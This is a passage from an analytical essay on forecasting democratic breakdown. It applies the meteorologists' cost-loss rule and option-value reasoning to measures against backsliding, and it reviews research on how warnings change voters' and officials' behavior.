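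*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a follow-up on the same forum in March 2026, argues the opposite, that markets are too slow to register danger. Its evidence is that the typical price across nine questions had moved by only 3 percentage points, while experts' ratings of American democracy had fallen by 14 points out of 100. This argument is weak because a rating measures how democratic a country is now, and it can fall a long way without a collapse in 2029 becoming much more likely. The dates don't match either, because Bright Line Watch's ratings fell by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025 and rose slightly between September 2025 and March 2026.

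In the comments on the October collection, a trader who had once ranked first on Manifold called the odds very misleading and proposed narrower questions, such as whether Trump would be president on March 1, 2029 without a constitutional amendment, which the trader put below 5 percent. A second was whether at least four of ten named opponents and judges would be in prison or murdered by the end of 2028. Another reader doubted that anyone could have named the right ten people in advance in countries that did become autocracies, and recalled that Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 had also followed a legal procedure. Narrow questions are easier to settle and bet on, but a government could end democracy in a way none of them covers.

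## When a probability justifies action

People can agree that the chance of a democratic breakdown is 20 percent and still disagree about what to do. The right response also depends on how bad a breakdown would be, how far a proposed measure would reduce the risk, and how much it would cost. About a century ago, meteorologists worked out how to combine these quantities to help people decide whether a forecast justified the expense of protecting themselves.

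### The cost-loss rule

A fruit grower will lose a crop worth L if there is a frost tonight, and can prevent the loss by spending C on heaters. The forecast gives frost a probability of p. Heating the orchard costs C whatever the weather does. Leaving it unheated costs L if the frost comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. The grower should therefore pay for the heaters when

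p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces this model to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. Liljas and Murphy (1994) report in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* that Ångström treated the ratio of protection cost to possible loss as a characteristic of each forecast user. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule gives the best results over a long series of decisions.

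The threshold can be very low. Richardson lists estimates of the cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road crew that grits the roads whenever the chance of ice is 13 percent is following the best policy, even though it will find no ice on most of those nights.

The grower's heaters prevent the whole loss, but no measure against a democratic breakdown is that effective. Let r be the share of the risk that a measure removes, so that it lowers the chance of breakdown from p to p × (1 − r). The expected loss it prevents is then p × r × L, and the measure is worth taking when

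p × r × L > C

L and C can be measured in any shared unit because only their ratio matters. Suppose that a breakdown would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the measure (L = 100, C = 1) and that the measure removes a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1). The measure is then worth taking when p × 0.1 × 100 is more than 1, or when p is above 10 percent. At 20 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 2 for a cost of 1, but at 1 percent it prevents an expected loss of only 0.1 and is not worth taking.

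A rule based on long-run averages is harder to justify for a country that may face a breakdown only once than for a road crew that makes this decision every winter. Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which works for a single decision too. People who especially dread the worst outcome will then act at lower probabilities than the money alone would justify. Carter likewise describes a business with little capital that protects itself more often than the long-run rule recommends because it wants to avoid a run of losses. Citizens who think their country can lose its democracy only once have a similar reason to act at a lower probability, but they should dread a breakdown just as much if their own remedy causes it.

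### When the remedy can cause a breakdown

Some measures against an incumbent can bring about the democratic collapse they are meant to prevent. A government that had no plan to suspend the constitution may do so in response to an indefinite general strike, and officers who depose a president to save democracy may decide to stay in power.

Let q be the chance that the measure itself breaks democracy when the threat was unreal. The threat is unreal with probability 1 − p, so the balance of benefits and costs becomes

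(p × r × L) − ((1 − p) × q × L) − C

Take the same measure as before and give it a q of 0.02, a one-in-fifty chance of destroying a democracy that was safe. At p = 20 percent the balance is

2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6

Richardson gives a general version of the rule, in which each combination of action and outcome has its own cost. With these numbers, that version raises the threshold from 10 percent to 25 percent, so a forecast of 20 percent no longer justifies the measure. A small q has this large an effect because, at 20 percent, the threat is four times as likely to be unreal as real, so each percentage point of q weighs as much as four percentage points of r.

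The table applies the formula to four measures, again with invented numbers and with L at 100.

| Measure | C | r | q | Worth taking if p is above | Balance at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers on call for election disputes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 2% | +0.18 |
| A costly campaign that can't backfire | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | +1 |
| The same campaign with a small risk of backfiring | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 25% | −0.6 |
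| Removing the government by force | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% | −15 |

Removing the government by force reduces the risk three times as much as the campaign does, but at a probability of 20 percent it is still by far the worst choice. The same probability can therefore support small, reversible steps and rule out drastic ones. It makes little sense to argue about whether 20 percent is "enough" without naming the measure. Somer and McCoy's strategic alarmists can take the threat seriously and still refuse to join an election boycott if they expect the boycott to have a low r, a high q or both.

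Errors in the forecast matter most near a threshold. If a panel of political scientists gives a breakdown a median chance of 50 percent, that figure, taken at face value, would easily justify the risky campaign. The correction for pessimism that Little and Bright Line Watch fitted to past surveys would lower that to 14 percent, enough to justify only the safe campaign.

The answer also depends on whose costs and losses the formula includes. When a business executive stops donating to the opposition as a precaution, most of the damage to democracy falls on other people. Anyone who counts only their own costs and losses will take too many precautions like this and too few that protect everyone.

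### Acting now or waiting

People who urge early action often argue that a breakdown would be impossible to reverse. Economists have studied this argument for the natural environment, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher later restated the model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). In this model, a society can develop a piece of wild land now or wait until it knows how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild. Development is permanent, so a society that develops now can't use what it learns later. If it waits, it can choose whichever use turns out to be worth more.

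Option value is the extra benefit of being able to choose after the news arrives, and it can't be negative. Fisher points out that it depends on the society learning something by waiting and still being free to choose once it has.

In the wilderness example, the option value counts against building, which is irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that environmental policy usually involves two opposing irreversibilities. Environmental damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early, but a company can't recover money spent on pollution-control equipment, which is a reason to wait until the need is clearer.

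The case for acting early to protect a democracy is stronger when a breakdown would be hard to undo, and weaker when the remedy would be hard to undo. If the threat turns out to be unreal, an opposition party can drop a lawsuit, but it can't easily put a deposed president back in office.

The campaign that can't backfire has a balance of +1 when the probability of breakdown is 20 percent. Suppose that an important court ruling is due next month, with a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 50 percent and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. People who wait will act only after the bad ruling, when the balance is 5 − 1 = 4. Since they have a one-in-three chance of needing to act, waiting is worth about 1.3 on average, which is better than the +1 from acting now, even though 20 percent is twice the threshold.

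This assumes that the campaign will work as well next month as today. If the delay cuts r from 10 percent to less than 8 percent, acting now is better. For the campaign with a small risk of backfiring, the case for waiting is much stronger, because acting now has a balance of −0.6 and waiting is worth +1 if r stays the same.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, analyze the same choice for the organizer of an outdoor event on Saturday, who can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast. They find that canceling on Thursday makes sense only if it costs less than canceling on Friday. People who say the opposition must act before it is too late should therefore be able to name what will become harder or impossible if it waits.

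Waiting for more evidence can sometimes make a remedy less likely to work. In Türkiye, a legal challenge that might have succeeded before the mass removal of judges in 2014 had worse prospects afterwards. In other cases, waiting brings both information and a remedy. Someone considering a general strike in the United States in early 2025 could expect to learn a great deal from the 2026 midterms and could also vote in them. That was a good reason to hold off on a strike unless it would help protect the elections.

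A democratic breakdown is also less permanent than the loss of a species. Democracy broke down briefly in Bolivia and Mauritius and then recovered, and Hungarian voters removed Orbán after sixteen years. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest when a breakdown could lead to a closed dictatorship. It is weaker for competitive authoritarianism, where the incumbent can still lose, although people may spend a large part of their lives under that incumbent first.

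### Adam Gurri's 20 percent

Adam Gurri has argued that a risk well below 50 percent is already an emergency. In *He Will Try*, published in the online magazine Liberal Currents before the 2024 election, he wrote that Trump was certain to try to cripple free and fair elections and that Trump's opponent would not. He then asked, "Is a 20 percent chance of losing our democracy too low?"

Tyler Cowen took the results of the 2026 midterms as proof that democracy was never in danger. Three days after the election, Gurri (2026) replied in *Was Democracy Ever in Peril?* that a 20 percent chance of Trump consolidating a competitive authoritarian regime had been a "fair, even conservative" estimate before the vote. He cited Trump's attempts to censor the media, punish law firms, interfere with election administration and use federal law enforcement against opponents. This estimate left an 80 percent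 chance that Trump would fail, so it was consistent with Gurri's prediction the previous December that his side would win at the ballot box.

He is right that people should take a 20 percent risk of a very large loss seriously, since they insure their houses against much smaller risks. His estimate is close to that of Metaculus forecasters, who in 2025 gave a 25 percent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. But most of the acts he lists are much stronger evidence of intent and attempts than of cooperation and success.

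Gurri's argument is strongest as a case for voting for the entire Democratic ticket, as he asked readers to do in 2024. Suppose a conservative reader thinks that four years of Democratic policies would be a tenth as bad as a breakdown (C = 10, L = 100), and that electing the Democrat would eliminate the risk (r = 1). The threshold is then 10 percent, well below Gurri's 20 percent. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but this reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm from Democratic policies in the same proportion, so the threshold hardly changes.

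The calculation assumes that the Democrat posed no risk to democracy. Gurri denies that the candidates were comparable, but a reader who thinks both posed a risk has to subtract one risk from the other. A Trump supporter who sincerely feared the Democrats could use the same formula, and the outcome would depend on whose probabilities were better supported.

Gurri's 20 percent is much less useful for deciding whether to call a general strike. With L at 100, it implies an expected loss of 20, which sounds like an emergency. But no measure recovers all of that loss, and some could add to it. Gurri has made his case if "emergency" means that people should look urgently for good measures. To justify extraordinary measures, he would still have to show that a particular one has a high enough r and a low enough q.

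### Guesses, enormous losses and rival dangers

The most damaging objection to such calculations is that nobody knows L or r. Pindyck makes the same complaint about environmental policy, where analysts never really know the benefits of preventing damage or even how much damage a policy will prevent. The result depends heavily on both L and r. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the safe campaign removes 2 percent of the risk or 30 percent. If it removes 10 percent, its threshold is 10 percent, but the threshold rises to 50 percent if the campaign removes only 2 percent and falls to about 3 percent if it removes 30 percent.

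The formula is still useful for finding how much of the risk an action must remove to be worthwhile. At p = 20 percent, with L = 100 and C = 1, the safe campaign must remove at least 5 percent. Whether it would do so is a better question to debate than whether people care enough about democracy. Anyone who joins the campaign or stays out of it is making a judgment about r, even without calculating it.

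A large enough L can justify almost anything. If someone insists that a breakdown would be a million times as bad as the cost of the safe campaign, the threshold falls to one in 100,000, and even the Texans who feared a takeover in 2015 might have had a case for expensive precautions. Pindyck notes a similar problem in research on global warming. Studies that allow for catastrophes tend to support stricter policies, but they have mostly assumed the catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.

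For measures that can backfire, however, a larger L raises the stakes on both sides. As L grows, C stops mattering and the threshold approaches

q ÷ (r + q) = 0.02 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 17 percent

The risky campaign is therefore never justified when the chance of breakdown is below about 17 percent, however terrible a breakdown would be. The requirement is very strict for remote threats. If the chance of breakdown is 1 percent and a measure would cut that chance by a tenth, a q of about one in a thousand is enough to cancel the whole benefit.

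A large loss L also doesn't justify a measure that has no effect. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution may lead to a catastrophe that permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. If the chance of catastrophe rises steeply with pollution, people should pollute less. If the chance is the same whatever they do, they should pollute more, since they gain nothing by holding back. Similarly, a frightening forecast doesn't justify a boycott that wouldn't change the incumbent's chances.

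Democratic breakdown also competes for attention with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers whose probability multiplied by loss can be just as alarming. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. A measure can therefore pass the cost-loss test and still be a poor use of limited resources. Suppose the volunteers and money for the safe campaign could instead go to a project with a balance of +2. At a 20 percent chance of breakdown, the campaign's balance is only +1, so the other project is better. The campaign would be the better choice only if the chance of breakdown were above 30 percent.

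This is a good argument against treating democracy as the only thing worth protecting, but a weaker one against measures that use few resources. A government unchecked by elections and courts may also handle the other dangers worse. If so, protecting democracy has benefits that a separate calculation for each danger would miss.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

An inflated forecast misleads people who have different decisions to make. Someone who thinks the chance of breakdown is 15 percent may understandably want to say 60 percent, because people ignore small numbers and the stakes are high. But the balance for the risky campaign is −1.2 at 15 percent and +4.2 at 60 percent, so a union leader who believes the forecast will think the campaign is clearly worthwhile when it would do harm on average. The exaggeration isn't needed to justify having lawyers on call, since they were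 already worth having at 15 percent.

Inflating the probability also counts the size of the loss twice. The forecaster raises p because a breakdown would be terrible, and the listener then multiplies it by an L that is large for the same reason. Listeners who suspect this will start to discount every warning, even from forecasters who have not exaggerated.

Weather forecasters face the same problem because their users have different thresholds. Richardson points out that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for users without knowing their costs and losses. Carter adds that a forecaster who simply predicts the more likely outcome in effect sets everyone's threshold at 50 percent.

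Richardson measured the effect using forecasts of rain five days ahead from the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with a C/L ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users. Similarly, "democracy will probably survive" is of little use to someone who would act once the risk of collapse reaches 10 percent, because the statement is true whether the risk is 5 percent or 45 percent.

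Forecasters, like other citizens, may recommend action, provided that they state the probability and the recommendation separately. Gurri did this when he put the probability at 20 percent and argued that this was already too high. A reader can accept his estimate and reject his conclusion, or the reverse.

A forecaster should also state what public response they are assuming. In the cost-loss rule, p is the chance of breakdown if nobody takes the measure being considered. A forecaster who says 20 percent may be expecting large protests and high turnout, and may think the risk would be 30 percent without them. Someone who decides from the 20 percent figure that protesting is unnecessary has used the wrong number, because the forecaster arrived at it by assuming that people would protest.

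## How warnings change what voters and officials do

Critics of dire warnings about democracy often say that the warnings help cause the collapse they predict. They fear that frightened voters will stay home, partisans will break the rules before their opponents do, and executives will accommodate the incumbent. Others usually reply that fear also moves people to defend a democracy in time. There is evidence for both views, but it comes from sources as different as voting records, tornado deaths and online surveys, and few of the studies directly tested a warning of democratic breakdown.

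### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) illustrated the idea with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumor spreads that it isn't. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the lines frighten other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at the start, as this rumor was. Afterwards, he noted, the prophet will "cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. In a footnote, he also mentioned the self-defeating prophecy, which he called the "suicidal prophecy".

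A forecast that comes true may have been accurate, or it may have caused the outcome it predicted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates the two cases by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. Merton's bank would have survived if depositors had trusted it, so the rumor caused its failure. A bank that was already insolvent would have failed whatever they believed. Economic historians apply this test to real banks by checking whether a bank's earlier finances predict its failure, and they suspect a self-fulfilling panic only when the finances don't explain it.

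The claim that alarm about democracy is self-fulfilling looks weak under the test. Merton's bank failed only because its depositors withdrew their money, but an incumbent can pack a court whether or not anyone predicted it. Levitsky and Way made their 2025 forecast in response to a president who had already tried to overturn an election, so it could at most have added to an existing risk. To show that it did, a critic would need evidence that the warning changed beliefs, that the new beliefs changed behavior, and that the behavior helped the incumbent.

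### Breaking the rules first

The best-studied harm from alarm is retaliation. People who expect their opponents to subvert democracy may decide to do it first. Alia Braley and four colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, in Springer Nature Communities, compares the problem to the fear of attack that can lead countries into war. It calls this a "subversion dilemma", in which both sides may prefer democracy but each is tempted to subvert it first if it expects the other to.

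*False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy* (Dizikes, 2023) describes research that began with a survey of 1,973 Americans. The survey listed seven undemocratic actions, such as banning the other side's rallies or reducing its polling stations. Democrats guessed that Republicans would accept 5.0 of the seven on average, but Republicans accepted only 1.2. Republicans guessed 5.2 for Democrats, who accepted 1.5. People who expected the most violations from the other side were also the most willing to break the rules themselves, even after controlling for strength of party identity, extreme policy views and dislike of the other party.

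The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, since people who want to break the rules may accuse their opponents to excuse themselves. So the researchers ran an experiment with 2,545 people. They asked everyone how willing the other side was to take each of the seven actions, and told a randomly chosen group the true figure after each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this group then rated their opponents' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.40, compared with 0.64 in the control group. They also became less willing to break the rules themselves and less willing to vote for hypothetical candidates who would. A second experiment, whose purpose was harder for participants to guess, gave similar results.

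The effect also appeared in Germany, outside the American two-party system. In *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025), the correction lowered people's own willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and 8 percent larger than in the original study. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same mutual suspicion in two studies of 2,200 Americans. Members of both parties valued features of democracy such as free and fair elections, but badly underestimated how much the other party valued them.

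All of these results come from survey answers. The studies also corrected beliefs about ordinary voters, whereas most warnings of democratic collapse are about leaders. Someone who misjudges what the average Republican wants may still be right about what a Republican president is planning. The experiments therefore give more reason to avoid saying "Republicans want to end democracy" than to avoid saying that a particular president wants to.

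The belief that Democrats stole the 2020 election is the clearest real case. Trump told his supporters that the other side had already subverted democracy, and more than a thousand people attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, many of them convinced they were saving an election. Gabriel Lenz, one of Braley's co-authors, thinks such claims lead Republicans to see Trump as offsetting an unfair advantage that Democrats had given themselves. Such suspicion exists in both parties. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites polls in which 59 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats thought the last presidential election their party had lost was illegitimate.

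Voters also support retaliation. In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts at Trump's urging to gain up to five seats. California's Democrats responded with a map designed to gain about as many. In November, about 64 percent of the state's voters approved it, temporarily setting aside districts drawn by an independent commission. Many of those voters presumably disliked partisan maps in principle. But they were reacting to something Texas had already done, so the vote doesn't show that a forecast alone would have had the same effect.

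Retaliation may also have limits. *Subverting Democracy in the Name of Democracy* reports experiments in which 5,008 people in the United States and Poland read a proposal that would subvert democracy, sometimes with a justification. People were more tolerant when their own party made the proposal, but presenting it as a defense of democracy did little to increase their tolerance. In Poland, where the design ensured that people noticed the justification, support rose slightly, and only among the party's own voters. So a politician can't easily win approval for a power grab by calling it protection from the other side.

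Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, found that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly reject violations of democratic norms. They conclude from this that political leaders don't need public support to violate these norms. If so, calming voters would remove only part of the danger.

### Staying home

Alarm might also persuade opposition voters that voting is pointless. The closest experimental evidence comes from ordinary election forecasts. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared forecasts of a candidate's vote share with forecasts of the candidate's chance of winning. The two can sound very different for the same race, because a candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote may have an 80 percent chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result, and some confused the two numbers.

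Westwood and colleagues had people play a voting game for money. Voting cost a small sum, and players earned more if their side won. Players voted less often when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning, but forecasts of vote shares had no such effect. The players had real money at stake, but the sums were small and their democracy was not at risk. The researchers also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted, but this is only a correlation and relies on self-reports.

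This study's main concern was complacency on the side that was ahead, and it suggested that forecasts favoring Hillary Clinton might have hurt her. It therefore doesn't prove that gloomy forecasts keep the opposition home. By the same logic, a forecast that the incumbent can't lose could keep some of the incumbent's own supporters home. The effect on the result depends on how much turnout falls on each side, and no study has measured that difference for a warning of democratic breakdown.

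Claims that an election is rigged more closely resemble warnings of democratic collapse. Sarah Birch (2010), in *Perceptions of Electoral Fairness and Voter Turnout*, used surveys from established and newer democracies and found that people who thought elections were fair were more likely to say that they had voted. However, people who don't plan to vote may find it convenient to call the election unfair.

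Georgia's two runoff elections in January 2021, which decided control of the Senate, provided a better test. Trump had spent the previous two months saying that Democrats had stolen the state from him. Jon Green and colleagues (2022), in *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia runoff election*, matched about 40,000 Twitter accounts to official voting records. People who had liked or shared posts promoting the fraud theories were slightly less likely to vote than their voting records predicted, and people who had shared posts against the theories were more likely to. The study measured actual turnout, but the differences were small, and the researchers could not show that the posts caused them.

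Somer and McCoy have only case evidence for demobilization, but it comes from countries further into democratic decline. Venezuela's opposition claimed fraud in a 2004 referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, then struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections later that year, before its election boycotts began. In Türkiye, opposition politicians admit privately that the contest is extremely unequal but take care to tell voters that the opposition can win. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed Türkiye's decline, though it did not stop it.

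Venezuela's opposition had just lost a referendum, which would discourage many people even without a claim of fraud. Still, the Turkish politicians' caution has little downside. Politicians who warn that "they will try to tilt the election, and we can still win" tell voters as much about the threat as those who say "the election is already over", and they also give people a reason to vote.

### Beating low expectations

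An incumbent can also benefit from being seen as dangerous. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato, 2023) presents a formal model in which citizens judge a leader partly against their expectations. The leader first lowers those expectations by challenging a democratic norm, then does less than citizens feared. Citizens are relieved, and the leader can end up more popular than without the challenge. This can happen even when most citizens value democracy, as long as they are unsure of the leader's motives.

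A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Score a president's respect for the courts from 0 to 10, and suppose that voters' support equals this score plus 1.5 times the amount by which it beats their expectations. A president who behaves normally scores 8, as everyone expected, and gets support of 8. Another president threatens to defy the courts. Voters see an even chance that this president will carry out the threat, for a score of 2, or back down halfway, for a score of 6, so they expect a 4. If the president backs down, support is

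6 + 1.5 × (6 − 4) = 9

This is better than the 8 for behaving normally throughout. If the president carries out the threat, support falls to 2 + 1.5 × (2 − 4) = −1.

If commentators persuade voters that the chance of defiance is 75 percent, the expected score falls to 3. Backing down halfway then earns the president support of 10.5, and full defiance earns 0.5. The warning helps the president in both cases, because partial restraint looks generous and full defiance shocks voters less.

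The last step goes beyond Grillo and Prato's model, in which the leader's own conduct lowers expectations and there are no outside forecasters. Nobody has shown how large the effect is among real voters. The effect could explain part of the recovery in Bright Line Watch's ratings of American democracy since April 2025, if political scientists had expected worse. But they may also have seen real improvement. The obvious protection is to judge a government by a fixed standard, such as whether it obeys court orders, instead of by what people feared a year earlier.

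### Crying wolf

A warning that doesn't come true may lead people to ignore the next one. Researchers have studied this mainly with natural hazards, where false alarms are easier to define. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places with higher and lower shares of false alarms, using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

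This is the strongest evidence for the crying-wolf effect because it counts deaths and injuries instead of opinions. But it doesn't show directly that anyone ignored a warning, and later work makes that explanation less certain. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates were unrelated to the real false-alarm rate in their county. The real rate also didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they did.

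Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found a similar pattern with hurricanes. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), they interviewed coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996. The evacuation for the first had proved unnecessary for many of them, but few gave that as a reason for staying or leaving when the second came.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory using the cost-loss decision of whether to treat icy roads. Participants received advice each night and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very frequent, and also when they were very rare, because advice that avoids nearly all false alarms also misses real freezes. A slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding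 the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

The crying-wolf effect is probably real when false alarms are very frequent, but weaker than the proverb suggests. It could easily be stronger in politics. Unlike the weather service, parties compete for votes, and citizens may suspect, as Somer and McCoy point out, that parties raise the alarm for their own benefit. Everyone also learns within an hour whether a tornado came, but people can argue for years about whether democracy broke down, so they will remember a warning as true or false depending on whether they liked it.

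Lost credibility matters most when people have to act before the danger is visible. Many South Koreans had dismissed Kim Min-seok's warning of martial law, but once Yoon declared it, nobody needed to trust Kim to see what was happening. Gradual backsliding is a harder case because there may never be a single event that makes the danger obvious.

### Complying in advance

Officials and firms have more power than most voters to help an incumbent, and they may do so before anyone orders them to. The historian Timothy Snyder calls this "anticipatory obedience", and the first lesson of his 2017 book *On Tyranny* is "Do not obey in advance." Officials and firms that expect the incumbent to win have a reason to seek favor early, and their cooperation makes the win more likely.

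In March 2025, Trump began issuing executive orders against large law firms that had employed his opponents or worked on causes he disliked. The orders threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss, one of the targets, settled within a week by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Skadden promised $100 million before Trump issued any order against it. Nine firms made such deals, worth almost $1 billion in total. Four others sued, and federal district judges struck down all four orders.

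Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that winning in court would not have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favor with the administration and might have left. This is close to Merton's bank run, because a client who might otherwise have stayed had reason to leave once other clients seemed likely to go.

These deals are real behavior, unlike survey answers, but they don't show how much any warning contributed. The firms faced or expected an executive order, and would probably have been frightened even if no political scientist had ever written about competitive authoritarianism. A forecast could still sway a hesitant partner by making resistance seem hopeless, though the firms that sued showed that it wasn't, at least in the lower courts.

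Officials make similar calculations. In the post-Soviet countries Henry Hale studied in *Patronal Politics* (2015), officials and business owners depended heavily on the president's favor. They rallied around presidents they expected to stay and deserted those they expected to leave, so beliefs about who would hold power next year could help decide who did. These countries have weak legal protections, and American civil servants and judges have less to fear. But Hale's argument is still useful for deciding how to word a warning. Predicting that a president will try to stay in power does not encourage officials to cooperate, but predicting that he will succeed may, because officials who expect him to fail have to consider that they could be prosecuted for helping him.

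### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people base their decisions on what they expect others to do, that can also work against an incumbent. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive with the support of one group but not if both resist. Each group would like to stop violations of its rights, but a group that resists alone suffers losses and achieves nothing.

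Suppose that a violation costs each group 4 and that resistance costs a group 1. If both resist, they defeat the violation and each loses only the 1. If one resists alone, it loses 5. A group that does nothing loses 4. Let q be the chance, in one group's view, that the other will resist. Resisting is the better choice when

(q × −1) + ((1 − q) × −5) > −4, or equivalently q > 0.25

A group that sees a 20 percent chance of support from the other will stay quiet, but at 30 percent it will resist, even if neither group has become braver or angrier. A ruler who can foresee their resistance won't attempt the violation, so a warning that raises each group's estimate of that chance enough can prevent what it warns about. The law firms' settlements had the opposite effect, because each one made the other firms think it less likely that anyone would join them in resisting.

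The ruler's best strategy is to wrong one group and share the gains with the other. The second group will then help the first only if it expects to need the same help later and the two agree on what counts as a violation. Weingast therefore stressed the value of a constitution or pact that defines violations clearly in advance, so that everyone can recognize one and expect others to recognize it too.

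Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2007) turned a version of this model into a laboratory game with money at stake, in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*. When the two players facing the leader could not communicate, the leader left both alone in only 7 percent of rounds. This share rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on the timing of the messages, when the two could send each other nonbinding messages about whether they meant to resist. But leaders who could read the messages also used them to choose which player to exploit, so public talk about resistance can reveal who is least likely to join it.

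South Korea's response to martial law fits the model well. Sending soldiers to the National Assembly was a violation that no one could mistake for ordinary policy. Lee Jae-myung broadcast live on his way to the building and asked citizens to meet him there, and the leader of Yoon's own party condemned the decree, so each side could see that the other was resisting. This is only one case, and the alarm came after the decree, which was too late to deter the attempt but early enough to defeat it.

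Gradual backsliding rarely offers such a clear line. Somer and McCoy argue that agreeing on a reading of the threat may matter more for the opposition than finding the "right" one, which makes sense if the main problem is coordination. That would also be a reason to save the strongest warnings for acts that people outside the opposition will recognize as violations. If activists call every bad policy the end of democracy, people can no longer take the phrase as a sign that others are about to act.

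Voelkel and colleagues ran the only large experiment on a warning of democratic collapse. They invited researchers and activists to propose short online treatments that might improve Americans' attitudes toward democracy, received 252 proposals, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. One treatment, a video about democratic collapse, showed unrest and police repression in countries such as Venezuela, Russia and Türkiye, followed by scenes from the attack on the Capitol, and warned Americans not to be complacent. Viewers then answered questions about how they could protect democracy.

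The researchers measured attitudes on scales from 0 to 100. Without treatment, average support for undemocratic practices by one's own party was 26.5, and average support for violence against the other party was 10.8. The table shows how four of the treatments changed these averages.

| Treatment | Change in support for undemocratic practices | Change in support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|
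| Correcting beliefs about the other party's respect for democracy | −5.76 | −1.62 |
| Video about democratic collapse | −4.74 | +2.29 |
| Video of partisans learning that the other side dehumanizes them less than they thought | −2.24 | −2.79 |
| Joint advertisement by rival candidates promising to accept the result | −2.17 | −2.00 |

The collapse video was the second most effective of the 25 treatments at reducing support for undemocratic practices. It also reduced support for undemocratic candidates, lowered denial of recent presidential election results and increased support for reforms such as automatic voter registration. These results are direct evidence that alarm does not always make people more willing to break the rules. The most effective treatment was the correction developed by Braley and colleagues, so fear of losing democracy and reassurance about the other party both helped.

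But the video was also the only treatment that increased support for partisan violence. The increase came from the most conservative Republicans, and Voelkel and colleagues suspect they were reacting to the footage of January 6, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest. A warning that blamed nobody in the audience might avoid this problem, though the experiment didn't test one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the frightening images from that of the questions about protecting democracy, which gave viewers something to do.

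In another treatment, telling people that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to do so increased their support for undemocratic practices. This complicates the idea that rule-breaking comes from fear, because the message should have made the other side seem less threatening. Reassurance seems to help when it concerns opponents' intentions but not their chances of winning.

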